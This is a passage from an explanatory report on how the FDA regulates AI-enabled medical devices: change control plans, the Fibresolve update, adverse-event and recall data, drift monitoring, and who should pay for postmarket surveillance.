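If a retrained model fails its tests, the maker can keep the old version, because the FDA does not treat skipping a planned change as a departure from the plan. Releasing the failed model would be a departure and would probably require a new submission first. A maker that released it without one could be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, for which the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

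A manufacturer that wants to change its plan will generally need to make a new submission too. Otherwise it could lower a pass mark whenever a model fell short.

The law also stops planned changes from becoming the baseline for other products without a new FDA review. When a company seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with a predicate that has a plan, it must use the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made under the plan. An updated version can be a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

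### How one device was updated

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under that plan. The developers retrained the model and tested it on a locked dataset that shared no patients with the training data. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. It also had to be "non-inferior" to the previous version in each patient subgroup, meaning not worse by more than a set margin.

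A hypothetical example shows how much data the subgroup test requires. The old version of a device detects 90% of cases in women, and the plan allows this sensitivity to fall by no more than 5 percentage points. The maker runs both versions on 200 women with the disease. The new version finds 10 cases that the old one missed and misses 10 that the old one found, so the measured sensitivity is unchanged. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 4.4 points, just narrow enough to rule out a 5-point loss. If the maker tested only 40 women, and the new version found two cases that the old one missed and missed two that it found, the interval would be nearly plus or minus 10 points. The new version would then fail because the data could not rule out a 5-point loss.

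Small losses can still add up if each version only has to be non-inferior to the one before it. Fixed targets like Fibresolve's prevent this for patients overall, but a subgroup needs its own fixed minimum or a comparison with the original version.

Users also need to know that the device has changed. The FDA recommends that makers state in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, makers should describe in the labelling the change, the data supporting it and the device's current performance. A hospital could then decide whether to repeat its own tests. However, makers can withhold trade secrets, so the hospital may not learn enough to repeat the maker's tests.

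### Few devices have a plan

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of them, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers also checked how much of each plan was public.

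| Reported publicly | Share of the 43 plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the maker will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The FDA reviews the full plan, so it may have seen items that are missing from the public record. But for about one plan in ten, a hospital could not learn from that record what the maker had permission to change. Where makers explained how they would notify users, 70% planned to revise the labelling or instructions and only 30% planned to contact users directly. Staff who already know how to use a device have little reason to reread its instructions, so many could miss an update.

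*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right and the 794 devices included all 168, the other 626 would have had only 15 plans. The studies probably counted plans differently.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. A simpler explanation may be that some makers do not expect to retrain their models, or cannot predict their next improvement well enough to describe it in a plan. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for managing changes to medical AI, notes that models on the market are generally locked after authorisation. The FDA has denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review, so plans remain an important way for makers of such software to avoid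 repeated submissions.

A locked model can perform worse over time as its patient population changes. This can happen even to a device with a pre-approved plan for changes if its maker never uses the plan. The FDA's guidance asks for real-world monitoring in the protocol only "as applicable", so detecting a decline may depend on the ordinary system for reporting problems.

### What adverse-event reports can show

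Makers, importers and health facilities must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA. Makers must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the resulting database, MAUDE, and linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance.

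Two products, one that identifies microorganisms in patient samples and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for 63% of the reports. The paper also attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but this doesn't match its own table, in which the four largest product categories account for 82%. Either way, most AI devices had few reports or none.

The two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the products' makers may simply be more diligent about reporting. MAUDE also does not record how often people use each device, so the number of reports does not show how often problems occur per use. Many of the glucose reports described mistakes by users, such as testing with an expired cartridge.

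The reports are also incomplete and sometimes misclassified. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Makers classified 91% of the events as malfunctions and two as deaths, but the text of both death reports indicates that the device was not responsible. In another case, a maker reported an injury after a heart test gave a patient a false negative result. After investigating, the maker attributed the error to a human analyst rather than the software.

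Better forms would fix some of these problems, but individual reports would still be poorly suited to detecting gradual decline. Suppose a device estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That result alone doesn't show a malfunction, because the estimate also implied a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. If the device gave the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, it would clearly be miscalibrated, but no single patient's record would show this.

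The same applies to a fall in sensitivity. If a classifier's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, it will miss 200 of every 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 100. A doctor who discovers one of these missed cases cannot tell whether the device would have caught it before the drop. Even if doctors reported every miss, they would reveal the decline only if someone also counted the cases the device caught. Researchers found the weakness of Epic's sepsis model by making this kind of comparison across thousands of hospital stays.

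Some failures go unreported because doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it without telling the maker. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that makers report every quarter on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use a device, and check its performance in different groups. This would help with changes the maker knows about, but a maker that doesn't know its customers have changed scanners couldn't report that change.

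### What recalls can show

In a recall, a maker removes or corrects a product that breaks FDA rules. For software, the correction can be an update. Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 events. Diagnostic or measurement errors were involved in 109 of these events, and 43% of the 182 came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

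The early recalls suggest that many faults were present from the start. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. If ageing models were a common cause of recalls, the rate should have risen. But the falling rate is weak evidence that models stay accurate, because a gradual decline in performance may never lead to a recall. Lee and colleagues could also count software updates only if makers labelled them as recalls, so their figures could miss corrections to drifting models.

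Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found 162 recalls among 878 AI devices. Makers attributed 68 of these (42%) to software design and were still investigating another 37. The two categories for changes to software account for only seven recalls, although the paper's abstract describes such changes as a substantial contributor. None of the 42 categories of cause is for changes in patients or data, so a maker that recalled a device because of drift would have had to list it under another cause. Makers of AI devices never chose the closest category, "software in the use environment".

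Both major studies of which makers recall devices found more recalls where clinical evidence was missing. Lee and colleagues estimated that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after allowing for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Only 43 devices were recalled, so the estimates from the study's statistical model were very uncertain.

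These are associations, and companies that test their products more thoroughly may also be more careful in other ways. Recall rates also differ with hardware. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Recall figures for "AI devices" therefore include many faults that may have little to do with the AI.

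### The FDA asks how to measure performance in use

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect and respond to changes over time (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Its questions covered performance measures, data sources, the results that should trigger action, and how people interact with the devices, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments closed on 1 December. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that draft guidance from earlier in 2025 discussed plans for detecting data drift after release.

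In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice again, this time about devices that use generative AI, such as language models. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not change any rules. Comments were due by 19 October.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It lists three forms this monitoring could take: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance. These would address a gap in the current quality rules, which require new checks after a design change but not after drift.

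Accepting weaker evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward would be worthwhile for patients only if monitoring led to action quickly. If a maker takes a year to collect the missing data, patients bear the risk in the meantime. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, adds that the FDA has been reluctant to make this exchange in practice, although earlier guidance allowed it. The discussion paper leaves open whether the new monitoring requirements would need new legal powers.

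The 2022 law already lets the FDA set performance requirements for the changes in a device's change control plan and require notification if the device does not work as intended under that plan. The large majority of AI devices have no plan, so these powers don't apply to them.

### Who should monitor, and who should pay?

A maker and a hospital each have part of what is needed for monitoring. The maker knows how the model works, can correct it and can compare results across many customers. The hospital has the patients' diagnoses and knows when it has bought a new scanner or changed a procedure. A maker can fairly argue that it cannot measure accuracy without the hospital's data. In several of the MAUDE reports, the maker of the glucose monitor could not investigate because users refused to help or never replied.

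Hospitals have a good case for leaving much of the work to makers. Suppose a hospital has radiologists label 384 images every quarter, the sample size used in the section on chest X-rays. At three minutes an image, that takes 77 hours a year for one algorithm. For 17 algorithms, as many as the Mayo Clinic monitors, it would take about 1,300 hours, or 33 working weeks. A small hospital could not spare the staff, and it would be repeating work that other customers of the same product were doing.

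Pooling the work would reduce the labeling each hospital has to do. If 20 hospitals shared one sample of 384 images, each would label about 19. The pooled sample could reveal a fault that affected all of them, but 19 images would provide almost no evidence about a problem at one hospital. Each hospital would still need simple local checks, such as how often the algorithm runs and what share of patients it flags.

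In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman (2025) argues that extra surveillance should focus on AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Coleman considers the general safety rules for medical devices enough for the rest, because additional monitoring would bring little benefit.

A rough calculation with invented figures supports the economic part of this argument. Suppose monitoring costs $20,000 a year, the device has a 5% chance each year of a serious decline, and monitoring reveals the decline nine months sooner. If the decline wastes $2,000 of staff time a month, the expected benefit of monitoring is $900 a year, far less than its cost. If the decline causes $100,000 of harm a month, the expected benefit is $45,000 a year, more than twice the cost.

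The likelihood that patients, equipment or treatment will change would be a better guide to which devices need attention than whether their outputs are unpredictable. If "unpredictable" means that the same input can produce different outputs, that test would leave out many models that are vulnerable to drift. For example, Epic's first sepsis model always gave the same score for the same inputs, but its alerts could still become less reliable.

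The chance that performance will decline is also hard to estimate for a device nobody has monitored. One option is to monitor a new device closely for its first year or two, then reduce the checks if its performance is stable and the possible harm is small. Close monitoring would resume after a switch to a new scanner, a major update or a change in the patient population.

Even if the maker does the monitoring, hospitals are likely to pay for at least part of it, because the maker can add the cost to its price. This would spread the cost among all customers, including small hospitals that could not run their own programme. But the maker would then be judging its own product, so hospitals would need access to the results and the right to have someone else check them. A purchase contract could guarantee both, and could also require the maker to give notice of every update and the hospital to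 supply enough confirmed diagnoses to measure accuracy.
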